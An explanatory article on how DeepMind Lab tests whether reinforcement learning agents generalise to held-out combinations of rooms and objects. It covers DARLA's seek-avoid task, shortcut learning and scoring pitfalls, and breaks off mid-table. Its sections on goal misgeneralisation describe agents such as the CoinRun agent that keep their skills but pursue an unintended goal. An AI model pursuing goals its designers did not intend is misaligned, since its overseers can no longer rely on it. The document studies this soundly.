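# Testing generalisation in DeepMind Lab with held-out combinations of rooms and objects

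## What does the test measure, and in what kind of environment?

Testing on held-out combinations helps show what an agent has learned from training. The agent is a program that steers a simulated body through a 3D room and receives only the picture from the body's camera. In a seek-avoid task, it gains a point for each object of one kind that it collects and loses a point for each object of another kind. Higgins, Pal and colleagues (2017), in *DARLA*, trained agents to collect cans and avoid hats in a room with green walls, then tested them without further training in a room with pink walls that also contained cans and hats.

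The agent has already trained in the pink room with other objects, so only the combination of that room with cans and hats is new. If the agent has learned that cans are good and hats are bad, it will behave as before, whatever the colour of the walls. But every can that earned it a point in training was in a green room, so it may have learned a narrower rule about cans seen against green.

The answer matters because nobody can train an agent in every setting it will meet. Higgins and colleagues had robots in mind, among other things. Data from the place where a robot will work can be expensive to collect, and sometimes nobody knows in advance what that place will look like. The robot's trainers then have to hope that what it learned about objects does not depend on the scenery. The pink room test measures how well that holds in one small case.

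A factor of variation is a property of the scene that a designer can set independently, such as wall colour, object type or lighting. Higgins and colleagues think of factors as the settings a graphics engine would need to draw the scene. A combination is a particular setting of several factors, such as hats and cans in the pink room. Researchers hold out a combination by excluding it from rewarded training and saving it for the test, although each of its parts appears somewhere in training.

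### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a score. At each step the agent receives an observation (here, the camera picture) and chooses an action, such as turning left or moving forward. The environment then advances one step and returns a reward, a single number. In the cans-and-hats task the reward is +1 for a can, −1 for a hat and 0 otherwise. An episode is one run from a fresh start to a stopping point, and the return is the sum of its rewards.

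The agent's rule for choosing is its policy, written π. Given what the agent has observed, the policy assigns a probability to each possible action. Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected return:

π* = argmax over π of E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H]

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, H is the number of steps in the episode, and E is the average over everything random, including the objects' positions and the actions sampled from the policy.

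Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) distinguish the environment from the task in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, a study of some two thousand publications on reinforcement learning environments. The environment determines which states are possible, what the agent can do and what happens next. The task sets the agent's goal, mainly through the reward, so one maze can be used for many tasks. The pink-room test instead keeps the task fixed and changes how the environment looks.

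In most current agents, the policy is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called weights. A colour image of 84 by 84 pixels goes in as 21,168 numbers, and a probability for each action comes out. *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) used a fairly simple design, with three layers of image filters feeding a memory of 128 units, which feeds a layer that scores the actions. The agent also took in a written instruction. During training, an algorithm makes small, repeated changes to the weights so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more probable.

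The network receives pixels and a score, but no explanation of what a can is. Any pattern in the pixels that helps predict the score can come to influence its actions.

### Why a high training score is not enough

If the agent scores almost perfectly in the green room, it could have learned "collect cans" or "collect cans when the walls are green". Both rules pick the same action in every situation the green room can produce, so they earn the same reward. More play in that room can't show which rule the agent learned, even with the objects in new positions.

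*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls the narrower rule a shortcut. Such a rule does well on the training data and on new data of the same kind, but fails under changed conditions where the intended rule would still work.

In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures with the same layout very well. When they moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, because it had learned to use location and ignore shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked in training, since the moons were smaller. They note that a different type of network, a convolutional one, could not have used location,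 because it applies the same small filters everywhere in the image.

Their cow example is closer to the green room. Image classifiers that recognise cows on grass can miss a cow on a beach, because grass was a good enough sign of "cow" in the training pictures.

The "intended" behaviour is what a person intended. Rewards from the green room don't determine what a can is worth in the pink room. A designer could have given cans a negative reward there, and then an agent that kept collecting them would be wrong. Geirhos and colleagues make much the same point about their stars and moons, where the network can't infer from the training pictures that it was meant to classify by shape. So the test measures whether an agent handles a case its rewards did not cover in the way its designers would. That seems a reasonable thing to want from an agent, but failing the test doesn't show that the agent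 made a mistake about its training data.

The usual number for this is the generalisation gap. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines it for agents that get no further training in the new setting, which is what "zero-shot" means:

GenGap(π) = R(π, training combinations) − R(π, held-out combinations)

R is the expected return, averaged over the combinations in question. In a made-up example, an agent that averages 9 points per episode in training and 3 in the held-out room has a gap of 6 points.

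The gap between training and test scores is misleading on its own. As the survey points out, a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of about zero. In the seek-avoid task, Higgins and colleagues filled each room with equal numbers of good and bad objects, so an agent that has learned nothing and bumps into everything collects as many hats as cans and scores around zero in both rooms. The gap is also reliable only if the two settings are about equally hard. If cans happened to stand out better against pink, the gap could understate a real failure to generalise. The survey recommends looking at the test score first and using the gap as a supplement, which suits this task well.

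### DeepMind Lab

The green and pink rooms are levels in DeepMind Lab, a platform that the AI company DeepMind built for its own research and released to the public in December 2016. It runs on the engine of Quake III Arena, a first-person shooter from 1999. The agent's body is a floating orb that moves by thrusters and carries a swivelling camera (Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, 2016, *Open-sourcing DeepMind Lab*).

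*DeepMind Lab* (Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, 2016) describes the environment's technical details. At each step the engine supplies the reward and an image from the agent's viewpoint. It can also supply depth and velocity readings, but in the designers' experience pixels and reward are enough to train an agent. The agent can look up, down, left and right, move forward and back, sidestep, crouch and jump, and it can do several of these at once. The game pauses until the agent's next action, so a slow network is not at a disadvantage.

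Speed still matters, because trial and error takes an enormous number of frames. Beattie and colleagues measured close to 1,000 frames per second at 84 by 84 pixels in one of the mazes, on a desktop machine with a graphics card. Juliani, Berges and colleagues (2018) write in *Unity* that modern algorithms need up to billions of samples. At that rate, a single copy of the game would take more than eleven days to produce one billion frames.

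DeepMind Lab is suitable for testing held-out combinations because researchers build each level with a short script in the programming language Lua, which controls the layout, the items and the reward for each item. A researcher can therefore swap the objects in a room without changing anything else. According to DeepMind's documentation, an episode lasts 90 seconds unless the script changes it, and levels that their makers have marked as test-only will not run until the user turns on a setting called allowHoldOutLevels.

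The first release of DeepMind Lab had no paired training and test levels for seek-avoid. It did have a level called seekavoid_arena_01, which Beattie and colleagues group with the simple fruit-gathering levels. Apples bring a small reward, melons a large one and lemons a small penalty, and the map never changes. A second level, stairway_to_melon, has the same fruit and goal on a different map, but Beattie and colleagues list the two only as examples, not as a training and test pair. On its own, a high score in seekavoid_arena_01 shows that the agent can tell lemons from apples in that arena, but not whether it could do so elsewhere.

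Two of the laser-tag levels in the same release randomly change the opponents' colours and textures every episode so that agents cannot rely on colour to spot them. This makes one shortcut useless during training. A test with held-out combinations instead leaves the shortcut available and checks afterwards whether the agent learned it.

### What a first-person view adds

The same test would work in a much simpler world, such as a flat grid seen from above. One icon could represent a hat and another a can, with green or pink squares around them. Each icon would look the same wherever it was placed, and the agent would see the whole grid at every step.

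In a first-person view, the same can covers a few pixels from across the room and fills much of the image up close. Objects appear to turn as the agent moves round them, block one another, and drop out of view when the agent looks away. There is always something behind them, usually a wall. The network receives "can" and "green" in the same grid of pixels, not as separate items, and the wall often takes up far more of that grid than the can. When Higgins and colleagues gathered images for their agent's visual system, they had to send a wall-avoiding agent through the rooms because close-ups of walls would otherwise have dominated the collection.

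Hill and colleagues found signs that agents generalise better in DeepMind Lab, despite its messy input, than in a two-dimensional grid. They trained agents to find an object by colour and shape ("find a red ball"), held out some pairings of colour and shape, and ran the experiment in both environments. On the held-out pairings, the agents got 97% right in DeepMind Lab and 91% in the grid. With five agents in each environment, that difference is not statistically significant.

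The result was clearer on a harder task, in which agents had to put an object on a bed after practising only lifting it. Agents in a 3D room, built this time in the Unity game engine, scored 63% on the held-out objects, compared with 40% in the grid. Hill and colleagues then changed the grid so that the agent saw only a five-by-five window centred on itself. This made the training task harder to learn but raised the test score to 60%, which accounts for most of the difference between the two worlds. Hill and colleagues attribute the improvement to the agent seeing the same object in many different frames as its view moves, which encourages the network to learn features that stay the same across those frames.

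It is hard to say how far this carries over to cans and hats, because Hill and colleagues held out pairings of an object with its own colour or with an action, not with a room. A moving camera shows an agent many sides of a hat, but as long as the hat stays in the green room, every view has the green room behind it.

### Where the platform stands now

In February 2018, DeepMind released the DMLab-30 suite, which included rooms_collect_good_objects, a seek-avoid level with separate training and test versions. The latest entry in DeepMind's *Releases* (2020) is from December 2020. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, DeepMind Lab's code was last changed on 4 January 2023. The project does not seem to be maintained, though DeepMind had not formally archived it as of spring 2025.

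The original DeepMind Lab has become difficult to install. DeepMind distributes it only as source code, with build instructions for Linux. The Farama Foundation, which documents an adapter for using the platform with current reinforcement learning software, warns on its *DM Lab* page that the build system is "currently broken" because of outdated dependencies. A community package, *dmlab-gym* on PyPI, keeps the original game code and makes it compile with recent tools, still only on Linux. Its 44 levels include seekavoid_arena_01 and both versions of rooms_collect_good_objects, so people can still run the test.

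Juliani and colleagues, who work for the company behind the rival Unity engine, said years ago that DeepMind Lab's graphics and physics were dated, and criticised its restriction to a first-person view. Both points are fair if the aim is to prepare an agent for the physical world. They matter less here, because the experiment mainly needs a room and an object that a researcher can change independently.

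DeepMind Lab still appears in new research. Tang, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents*, tested a system in which a large vision-language model writes instructions for a small, fast controller. One of their seven environments was a DeepMind Lab level about finding goals in a maze. Tao and Konidaris (2026), in *JAXenstein*, rebuilt six of DeepMind Lab's navigation mazes in a faster engine, arguing that first-person tasks are crucial for testing how agents explore and cope with seeing only part of their surroundings. The mazes are still not trivial, as all three standard learning methods that Tao and Konidaris tried did poorly in the smallest one with a fixed goal.

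Neither paper covers the seek-avoid levels. JAXenstein is currently poorly suited to them because it draws objects as fixed sprites, flat pictures that look the same from every side, so a hat's apparent shape would no longer change as the agent moved around it.

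## How are the rooms and objects divided between training and test?

The 2017 experiment had four types of object, which Higgins and colleagues always placed in the same two pairs, hats with cans and cakes with balloons. A room contained one pair at a time. With two wall colours, this made four combinations of colour and pair, and the agent trained for reward in three of them.

| | Hats and cans | Cakes and balloons |
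|---|---|---|
| **Green room** | Training with reward | Training with reward |
| **Pink room** | Test only | Training with reward |

Balloons and cans each earn the agent 1 point, and cakes and hats each lose it 1 point. These values are the same in both rooms and in the test. The three training combinations make up the source domain, where the agent learns from reward. Hats and cans in the pink room make up the target domain, where the researchers only record the agent's score.

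Including cakes and balloons in training makes the test much easier to interpret. Suppose the agent had trained only with hats and cans in the green room. It would see pink walls for the first time in the test, and the unfamiliar colour alone might explain a poor result. An agent that has learned to collect balloons in the pink room can clearly see and steer there, so if it still fails with cans and hats, the new combination is a much more likely cause.

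Using cakes and balloons in the green room as well makes the task easier to generalise from. Higgins and colleagues explain the idea behind their agent with an imagined source domain that has oranges in blue rooms and apples in red rooms, and a target domain with the two swapped. In that example, wall colour and fruit always go together during training. In their experiment, cakes and balloons appear in both rooms with the same values, so the agent gets some evidence that wall colour doesn't change an object's value, but only for one of the two pairs of objects.

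Each training episode uses one of the three combinations at random. If all three are equally likely, the agent spends two thirds of its episodes in the green room and two thirds with cakes and balloons. The pink room appears in only a third of episodes, as do hats and cans. The test therefore puts the less practised pair of objects in the less visited room, which could make the held-out combination a little harder for reasons unrelated to what the agent has learned about walls.

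It also matters that the pairs are fixed. Two rooms and four object types give eight room-object combinations, and rewarded training covers six of them. The missing two are the hat and the can in the pink room, and the agent faces both at once in the test. There are no balloons, so it can't earn points from an object it already knows to be good in that room.

### The rules of an episode

Each episode starts with equal numbers of the two object types scattered around the room and the agent at a random spot. The agent sees 84 by 84 pixel colour frames. At each step it picks one of eight actions, far fewer than the combinations of moves that DeepMind Lab allows.

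An episode lasts at most 60 seconds. If the agent collects every good object before then, a new episode begins immediately. The score for an episode therefore can't exceed the number of good objects in the room, and an agent that clears them in 20 seconds scores no more than one that takes 50. The agent still has a reason to hurry during training, because the algorithms maximise a discounted sum of rewards:

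R = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so a can now is worth more than the same can later.

The early restart also slightly raises the score of an agent that picks up everything it meets, which would otherwise be around zero. The episode stops when it takes the last good object, which may save it from some of the bad ones. Say there are n objects of each type and the agent collects them in random order. Any particular bad object comes after all n good ones with probability 1/(n + 1), so on average the agent escapes n/(n + 1) of the bad objects. If it has time to clear the room, its expected score is

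n − (n − n/(n + 1)) = n/(n + 1)

which is just under one point. A small positive score in the held-out room is therefore no proof that the agent can tell cans from hats.

### The stage without rewards

Higgins and colleagues add another training stage before their agent, DARLA, learns the seek-avoid task. In this stage, a separate vision network learns to turn camera frames into a short internal description. The researchers then fix the network's weights, and the agent learns the task from these descriptions instead of raw pixels.

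The frames for this first stage come from a different set of combinations, in which every type of object appears in both rooms. Hats and cans appear in the pink room here, but paired with other types. Higgins and colleagues call the set they used minimal. Each room has to show four types, two at a time, so the set needs at least two pairings per room, or four combinations in all. Pairing hats with balloons and cans with cakes in both rooms would be enough.

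| Domain | Rooms and objects | Reward | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-free | Every object type in both rooms, in other pairings | None | To describe what the camera sees |
| Source | The three training combinations | +1 or −1 per object | Which actions to take |
| Target | Hats and cans in the pink room | +1 or −1 per object, for scoring only | Nothing further |

Higgins and colleagues showed every object in every room so that the network would learn from its training pictures to treat the room and the object as independent factors. If hats had appeared only against green walls, this unintended link in the pictures might have led the network to encode hats and green together.

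For DARLA, "zero-shot" means that the agent has received no reward for cans or hats in the pink room, although its vision network has already seen both there. An ordinary agent that learns only in the source domain first sees a hat against pink walls during the test.

### The split as two ways of sampling

Higgins and colleagues also define the split formally, which makes it easier to compare with other tests. They describe each domain as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning problem. It consists of the possible states, the available actions, a rule for how one state leads to the next, and a reward function. The source and target domains have the same actions and similar rules and rewards, but their states can look quite different.

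Let Ŝ be the set of all possible combinations of factors. A sampling process G picks one combination ŝ from that set, and a simulator Sim turns it into the picture s that reaches the agent's camera:

Source: ŝ ~ G_source(Ŝ), then s ~ Sim(ŝ)

Target: ŝ ~ G_target(Ŝ), then s ~ Sim(ŝ)

The symbol ~ means "drawn at random from". Sim is the same in both lines, because DeepMind Lab draws all the rooms, and only G changes. If the training combinations are equally likely, the two processes give these probabilities:

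| Combination | G_source | G_target |
|---|---|---|
| Green room, hats and cans | 1/3 | 0 |
| Green room, cakes and balloons | 1/3 | 0 |
| Pink room, cakes and balloons | 1/3 | 0 |
| Pink room, hats and cans | 0 | 1 |

No combination of room and object can appear in both domains. But pink walls, hats and cans each have a positive probability in the source domain, so every wall colour and object in the test is familiar from training. Higgins and colleagues call this interpolation. Combinatorial interpolation is a more specific name, because the test uses new combinations of known values rather than intermediate values, such as a wall colour halfway between green and pink.

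They tested extrapolation, where the values themselves are new, with a simulated robot arm that had to reach for an object. The target domain had object colours that never appeared in training, and camera angles and positions that barely overlapped with those used in training. They also moved the trained agent from the simulated arm to a real one. In that case G stays the same and Sim changes, because the real world has shadows and reflections that the simulation left out.

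Of these changes, the one in DeepMind Lab is probably the mildest, because the agent doesn't have to cope with an unknown colour or an unfamiliar kind of image. A failure there is therefore a better guide than a success to how the agent would do in the real world.

DeepMind later used the same distinction to name some of its public levels. Its October 2019 release includes several memory tasks that have a training version and a version whose name ends in "holdout_interpolate". Most of these tasks also have a version whose name ends in "holdout_extrapolate".

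### The public level

Other researchers can use the ready-made version of the task, rooms_collect_good_objects, which is the seek-avoid level in DMLab-30. DeepMind's announcement, *Scalable agent architecture for distributed training*, describes the suite as a set of deliberately varied tasks. The tasks share the same actions and form of observation so one agent can train on all of them.

Only two of the suite's 30 levels, rooms_collect_good_objects and rooms_exploit_deferred_effects, have separate training and test versions. The other 28 have a single version each, so an agent can score well on them without handling any held-out combination.

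The public level appears to use the same pink and green rooms, four types of object and rewards as the 2017 experiment. The training version leaves out some combinations of rooms and objects, and the test version uses those combinations. DeepMind's release notes give the names of the two versions but not their contents. Anyone who needs the exact combinations can find them in the level's Lua script, and they may not match the 2017 table.

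The rule for ending an episode seems to be different. As later researchers have described the level, an episode ends when the agent has collected ten objects, whether good or bad, or after 900 steps. That would still be 60 seconds for an agent that acts 15 times a second. In the original experiment, picking up a hat cost a point and a little time. Under the ten-object rule it also uses up one of the ten places. An agent that collects ten objects, g of them good, scores

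g − (10 − g) = 2g − 10

so the maximum is 10, and each mistake lowers the score by 2. The agents in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) average between 9.3 and 10.0 on the test version. For an agent that always collects ten objects, 9.3 works out at roughly one bad object every three episodes.

The test version always uses the held-out combination of room and object pair, though the positions of the objects can change from episode to episode. Three of the four 2017 combinations are used in training, so if the test chose among all four at random, about three quarters of its episodes would repeat training combinations. An agent that scored 10 in those episodes and 0 in the held-out combination would then average about 7.5, which would look like fairly good transfer.

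Any random choice of room and pair must therefore be limited to held-out combinations. If there is only one such combination, as in 2017, no choice is needed. A researcher who is unsure what the test version does could check by watching a few dozen episodes and noting which objects appear in which room.

DeepMind did not release a third version for the reward-free stage, so to repeat the whole DARLA procedure on the public level, a researcher would have to build extra rooms with the other pairings or collect the pictures in some other way. An agent that trains only on the training version does not see the held-out combinations before the test. In that respect, the public test is stricter than the one used for DARLA.

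### Keeping the test version out of training

The test version is useful only if nobody trains on it. Its name differs from the training version's by one word, and a program that trains an agent on every level in the suite could easily include both. The agent would then earn reward in the held-out room during training, and its test score would no longer measure transfer.

The allowHoldOutLevels setting guards against this. DeepMind added it in February 2019, a year after releasing the level. DeepMind's documentation lists the setting as off by default, so users have to turn it on to run a level whose script is marked test_only.

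The guard protects against little besides accidents. The setting controls whether a level can run, not whether the agent learns while running it, so someone who switches it on for an evaluation and leaves it on could still train on the test rooms by mistake. Experiments from 2018 lacked even this protection, and the researchers had to keep the two versions apart themselves. For any score on the test version, it's worth checking which version the agent trained on.

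Another setting, mixerSeed, has been available since May 2018 and changes the behaviour of all the platform's random number generators. Researchers can use it to give the test its own series of random layouts, so that the agent isn't just repeating a route it learned in training.

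## Which wrong rules would still earn full reward in training?

An agent can earn full reward in the three training combinations without learning that cans are good everywhere. It can't do this using wall colour alone, because each training room contains as many bad objects as good ones. An agent that collected everything in green rooms and nothing in pink ones would score about zero in both.

Mutual information puts a number on this. It measures how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

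I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before X is known, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains once X is known. Both are measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Here X is the wall colour and Y is whether a randomly chosen object is good. Half the objects in green rooms are good, and so are half the objects in pink rooms. The uncertainty is therefore one bit both before and after the agent sees the walls, so wall colour carries 0 bits about an object's value.

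Wall colour carries some information about which pair of objects is in the room. If the three training combinations are equally likely, cakes and balloons appear in two thirds of episodes and hats and cans in one third, so the uncertainty about the pair is 0.918 bits. Pink walls remove all of this uncertainty, because pink rooms contain only cakes and balloons in training. Green walls leave 1 bit, and two thirds of episodes have green walls, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.667 bits. Wall colour therefore provides about 0.25 bits of information about the pair.

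Higgins and colleagues do not calculate these figures, which follow from the design of the split. The figures suggest that the pink room is a poor test of whether an agent can ignore scenery that predicts reward. But it can detect an agent that relies on some combinations of rooms and objects being absent from training, where pink walls always appeared with cakes and balloons.

In Higgins and colleagues' illustration, a much harsher case, good oranges appear only in blue rooms and bad apples only in red ones. If the two rooms are equally common, wall colour gives one bit of information about value, as much as the fruit does. An agent could ignore the fruit, collect everything in blue rooms and nothing in red ones, and earn full reward. If the rooms were then swapped, it would collect every apple and leave every orange.

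Higgins and colleagues argue that an agent in that situation is likely to learn the fruit and the room as one unit, since this is arguably the most efficient way to maximise reward. The argument is weaker for cans and hats, where an agent has four values to learn if it ignores the walls and six if it stores each object together with its wall. Neural networks don't reliably learn the rule with the fewest values, but the fruit example probably makes this shortcut seem more likely than it is in the experiment.

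The balance depends on leaving both hats and cans out of the pink room. If only cans were missing, and hats, cakes and balloons appeared there in equal numbers, two thirds of the objects in the room would be bad, so pink walls would be evidence that an object was bad.

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, studied a task where an omission of this kind harms generalisation. A network sees a context and two features, and the context determines which feature gives the right category. Over the full set of cases, context alone doesn't predict the category. They then left out every case where the first feature indicated category 2 and the second indicated category 1. In the remaining cases, context alone predicted the right category two thirds of the time, but in the omitted cases it always predicted the wrong one. The image networks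 they trained on the remaining cases did worse than chance on the omitted ones.

### Rules that fit all three training combinations

The candidate rules below come from reasoning about the design, not from looking inside a trained agent. Each rule correctly sorts the objects in green rooms and separates balloons from cakes in pink rooms, so it earns full reward in training. The numbers are for an illustrative held-out room with ten cans and ten hats, and an agent with time to reach every object it goes for.

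| What the agent does in pink rooms | Cans collected | Hats collected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects cans and balloons, as in any room | 10 | 0 | +10 |
| Collects anything that isn't a cake | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Collects balloons and nothing else | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes by a cue that balloons have and cakes lack; hats have it, cans don't | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Goes by a cue that balloons have and cakes lack; cans have it, hats don't | 10 | 0 | +10 |
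| Matches objects to templates that include the wall behind them | Not determined | Not determined | −10 to +10 |

The zero for an agent that collects everything ignores the 2017 rule for ending an episode early, under which it would average about 0.9.

The rules "anything that isn't a cake" and "balloons and nothing else" produce identical behaviour in training, because pink rooms there contain only balloons and cakes, but the two rules treat unfamiliar objects in opposite ways.

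An agent could also tell those two apart by a superficial cue. Balloons may be rounder, float higher or have more of some colour, and any one of these differences would be enough to earn full reward in a pink room. Training never tests such a rule on hats and cans in a pink room, so either object may have the cue or lack it. If both have it, the agent collects both, and if neither does, it collects neither. If only hats have it, the agent's preferences reverse.

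If only cans have it, the agent scores +10 without carrying over anything it learned about cans. This seems to be the most awkward case for the test, because a perfect score in the held-out room would be a coincidence. With just one held-out pair, the score alone couldn't show this.

The template rule needs six stored patterns, one for each combination of object and wall colour seen in training. A can against a pink wall matches none of them, so what the agent does there depends on how its network treats a partial match.

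### When the rule runs out

Two settings of a network's weights can do equally well in training but differ on the test. Which one training produces depends on chance, such as the random starting weights, and on the network's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to favour some solutions over others (Shah, Varma and colleagues, *Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022).

Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory gives a rough idea of what to expect for a can in the pink room. It covers kernel models, which estimate the value of a new input from its similarity to the training inputs and can approximate neural networks under some conditions. They assume that similarity depends only on how many parts two inputs share. For a pair of parts that never occurred together in training, the model's output must then be a sum:

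f(pink, can) = f_room(pink) + f_object(can)

A familiar pair, such as a can in a green room, has a third term specific to that pair. The model usually stores some of the can's value in this term, and that portion doesn't carry over to a new room. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak.

The arithmetic for this split is short, although it is an application of their theory and not one of their experiments. Say two pictures have similarity 1 if they share both room and object, 0.4 if they share one of these, and 0 if they share neither. The model gives a weight p to the green-room can and −p to the green-room hat. Balloons and cakes have no net effect on cans, because each good one cancels a bad one. To give a can in the green room its value of 1, the model needs

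p × (1 − 0.4) = 1, so p = 1.67

In the pink room, the can still shares its object with the green-room can, but it shares nothing with the green-room hat:

f(pink, can) = 1.67 × (0.4 − 0) = 0.67

The can keeps two thirds of its usual value, and a hat likewise keeps two thirds of its penalty. Cans still rank above hats, so an agent that acted on these values should score close to +10. But if sharing one part gave a similarity of only 0.05, the can's value would drop to about 0.05, and the agent might ignore it. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that certain very deep networks with random weights approach this extreme, where they work like look-up tables.

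The calculation treats all four objects as equally unlike one another, which isn't true of real images. If a can looks more like a cake than like a balloon, the effects of the pink-room cakes and balloons no longer cancel, and the can takes on some of the cake's penalty. A strong enough resemblance would make a good object seem like one to avoid. The theory also describes fitting known values, not learning by trial and error, so it can only be a rough guide to a seek-avoid agent.

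Lippl and Stachenfeld trained convolutional networks to add two digits in an image and tested them on new pairs of digits. The closer together the digits were, the more the networks encoded them as a unit, and the more their answers for new pairs shrank towards zero. This is a reason for some pessimism, because a can in a first-person view often has the wall directly behind it, with no distance between the two in the image.

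Chance can also change the outcome between training runs. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to find a yellow line in mazes, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding mazes where the line blocked the way. This agent seems to have followed colour more than shape.

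*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) repeated the experiment in a simpler maze and trained more than 1,000 agents across all its experiments. In one set of 100, the agents differed only in their random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the training mazes. Most of these agents strongly preferred the gem to a red line, but several had no preference. When the line was green, many chose the line and others still chose the gem.

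Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace much of this to how a computer stores colour. Yellow is a mixture of the red and green channels, and an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either one. An agent that relies on the green channel will then go to a green line too. Something similar could happen with cans and walls, though this is speculation. Green walls are dark in the red channel and pink walls are bright in it, so an agent that finds cans by their brightness in red might fail to see them against pink walls.

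Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in small mazes, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between two objects, but the choices were more orderly than this might suggest. When Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit them.

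In these mazes, shape tended to matter more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found. An agent that goes wrong in the pink room may therefore make the same mistake quite consistently, but it would be hard to predict which mistake. These agents all saw their mazes from above, so even the consistency might not carry over to a first-person view.

### Why a score near zero is hard to interpret

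In the illustrative room, an agent scores 0 if it collects all twenty objects, if it collects none, or if it wanders about and bumps into three cans and three hats. A group of agents also averages 0 if half score +10 and half score −10, even though no agent in the group scores 0. Higgins and colleagues report the average reward per episode across several training runs, so any of these cases could look the same in their results.

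*Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017), about agents that follow written instructions in a similar setting, explains why the scoring works this way. Where possible, it balances the rewards so that an agent acting at random can expect zero. Agents then can't do well through a crude strategy that ignores the instructions. The drawback is that every crude strategy gets roughly the same score, so a researcher can't tell from the score which one the agent is using.

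Counting good and bad pickups separately solves most of this. In *Towards Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Common Sense*, d'Avila Garcez, Dutra and Alonso (2018) make a closely related argument about a flat grid game with the same +1 and −1 rewards. Earlier work on the game sometimes reported only the percentage of collected objects that were good. They argue that researchers should also report the total score, because an agent that collects very few objects can still have a high percentage.

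Their results show how far the percentage of good objects and the total score can diverge. They trained agents on a fixed layout and tested them on random ones. Only 15% of the objects one agent collected were good, but its total score was higher than a standard agent's. In many runs it collected nothing, which lowered its percentage but kept its score from falling.

For the seek-avoid task, the two raw counts are better still. If an agent collects g good objects and b bad ones, its score is g − b and its percentage is g/(g + b). Together these measures usually determine both counts, but not when g equals b, which is when the measures would be most useful. The score is then 0 and the percentage is 50%, whether the agent collected one of each or ten of each.

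Reporting the counts separately for each trained agent would also help. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents on one task and found only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A handful of training runs would most likely not produce such an agent, and averaging across agents would hide its preference.

Some bad pickups will be accidents, since an agent heading straight for a can may run into a hat on the way. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured this by making one of the two objects in their maze invisible, and the agent still stepped on it about 20% of the time. Making the hats in the pink room invisible would give a similar baseline for how many hats an agent hits without aiming for them.

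### Competent agents with the wrong goal

A score of −10 would be the clearest sign of what Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new setting keeps its skills but seems to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. They contrast this with a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. An agent that collects ten hats and avoids ten cans has to see well, steer well and tell the two apart, so its only mistake is which of them it collects.

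The best-known example from Langosco and colleagues is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. It had learned to go right, which had always led to the coin in training.

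CoinRun resembles the oranges and apples more than the pink room, because the coin's position in training predicted the reward perfectly. In the seek-avoid task, wall colour doesn't predict reward by itself, so a wrong rule that still earns full reward would have to be more complicated, such as "in pink rooms, anything but cake". That may make goal misgeneralisation less likely in the pink room, though the design doesn't rule it out.

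In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to pursue it. A few rewarded episodes with hats and cans in the pink room might similarly help a seek-avoid agent learn the intended rule, but that combination would then no longer be held out.

Shah and colleagues add to the definition the condition that the agent must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. By their provisional test, an agent is capable if it can learn to do the task well with little extra training compared with learning from scratch. If an agent collects nothing in the pink room, researchers could briefly train a copy of it there with reward and see how quickly it improves. Rapid improvement would suggest that the original agent could already see and reach the cans, while slow improvement would point to a problem with its vision or steering.

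An agent that collects all twenty objects is a less obvious case. It scores about the same as one stuck in a corner, but it is good at collecting objects. It probably counts as goal misgeneralisation under either definition.

Shah and colleagues also show that a capable agent can score lower than a broken one. In one of their 3D tasks, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and scored well below zero. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. Similarly, an agent that can't move in the pink room would outscore one that competently collects hats.

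### Tests that would tell the rules apart

After the main CoinRun experiment, Langosco and colleagues still had two explanations for the agent's behaviour. It might have learned to move right or to move to the wall at the end of the level. To distinguish between them, they made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, which favours "move right".

Equivalent tests for the pink room would be fairly easy to build, since a short script controls each level. The proposals that follow are inferences from the design. One is to break up the usual pairs. Higgins and colleagues already had mixed pairs in the rooms for their reward-free stage, so they would have needed little new material. With ten objects of each type, the predicted scores in the pink room are:

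| What the agent does in pink rooms | Hats and cans | Hats and balloons | Cakes and cans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects cans and balloons | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Collects anything that isn't a cake | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| Collects only balloons | 0 | +10 | 0 |
| Goes by a cue that balloons and hats share | −10 | 0 | 0 |
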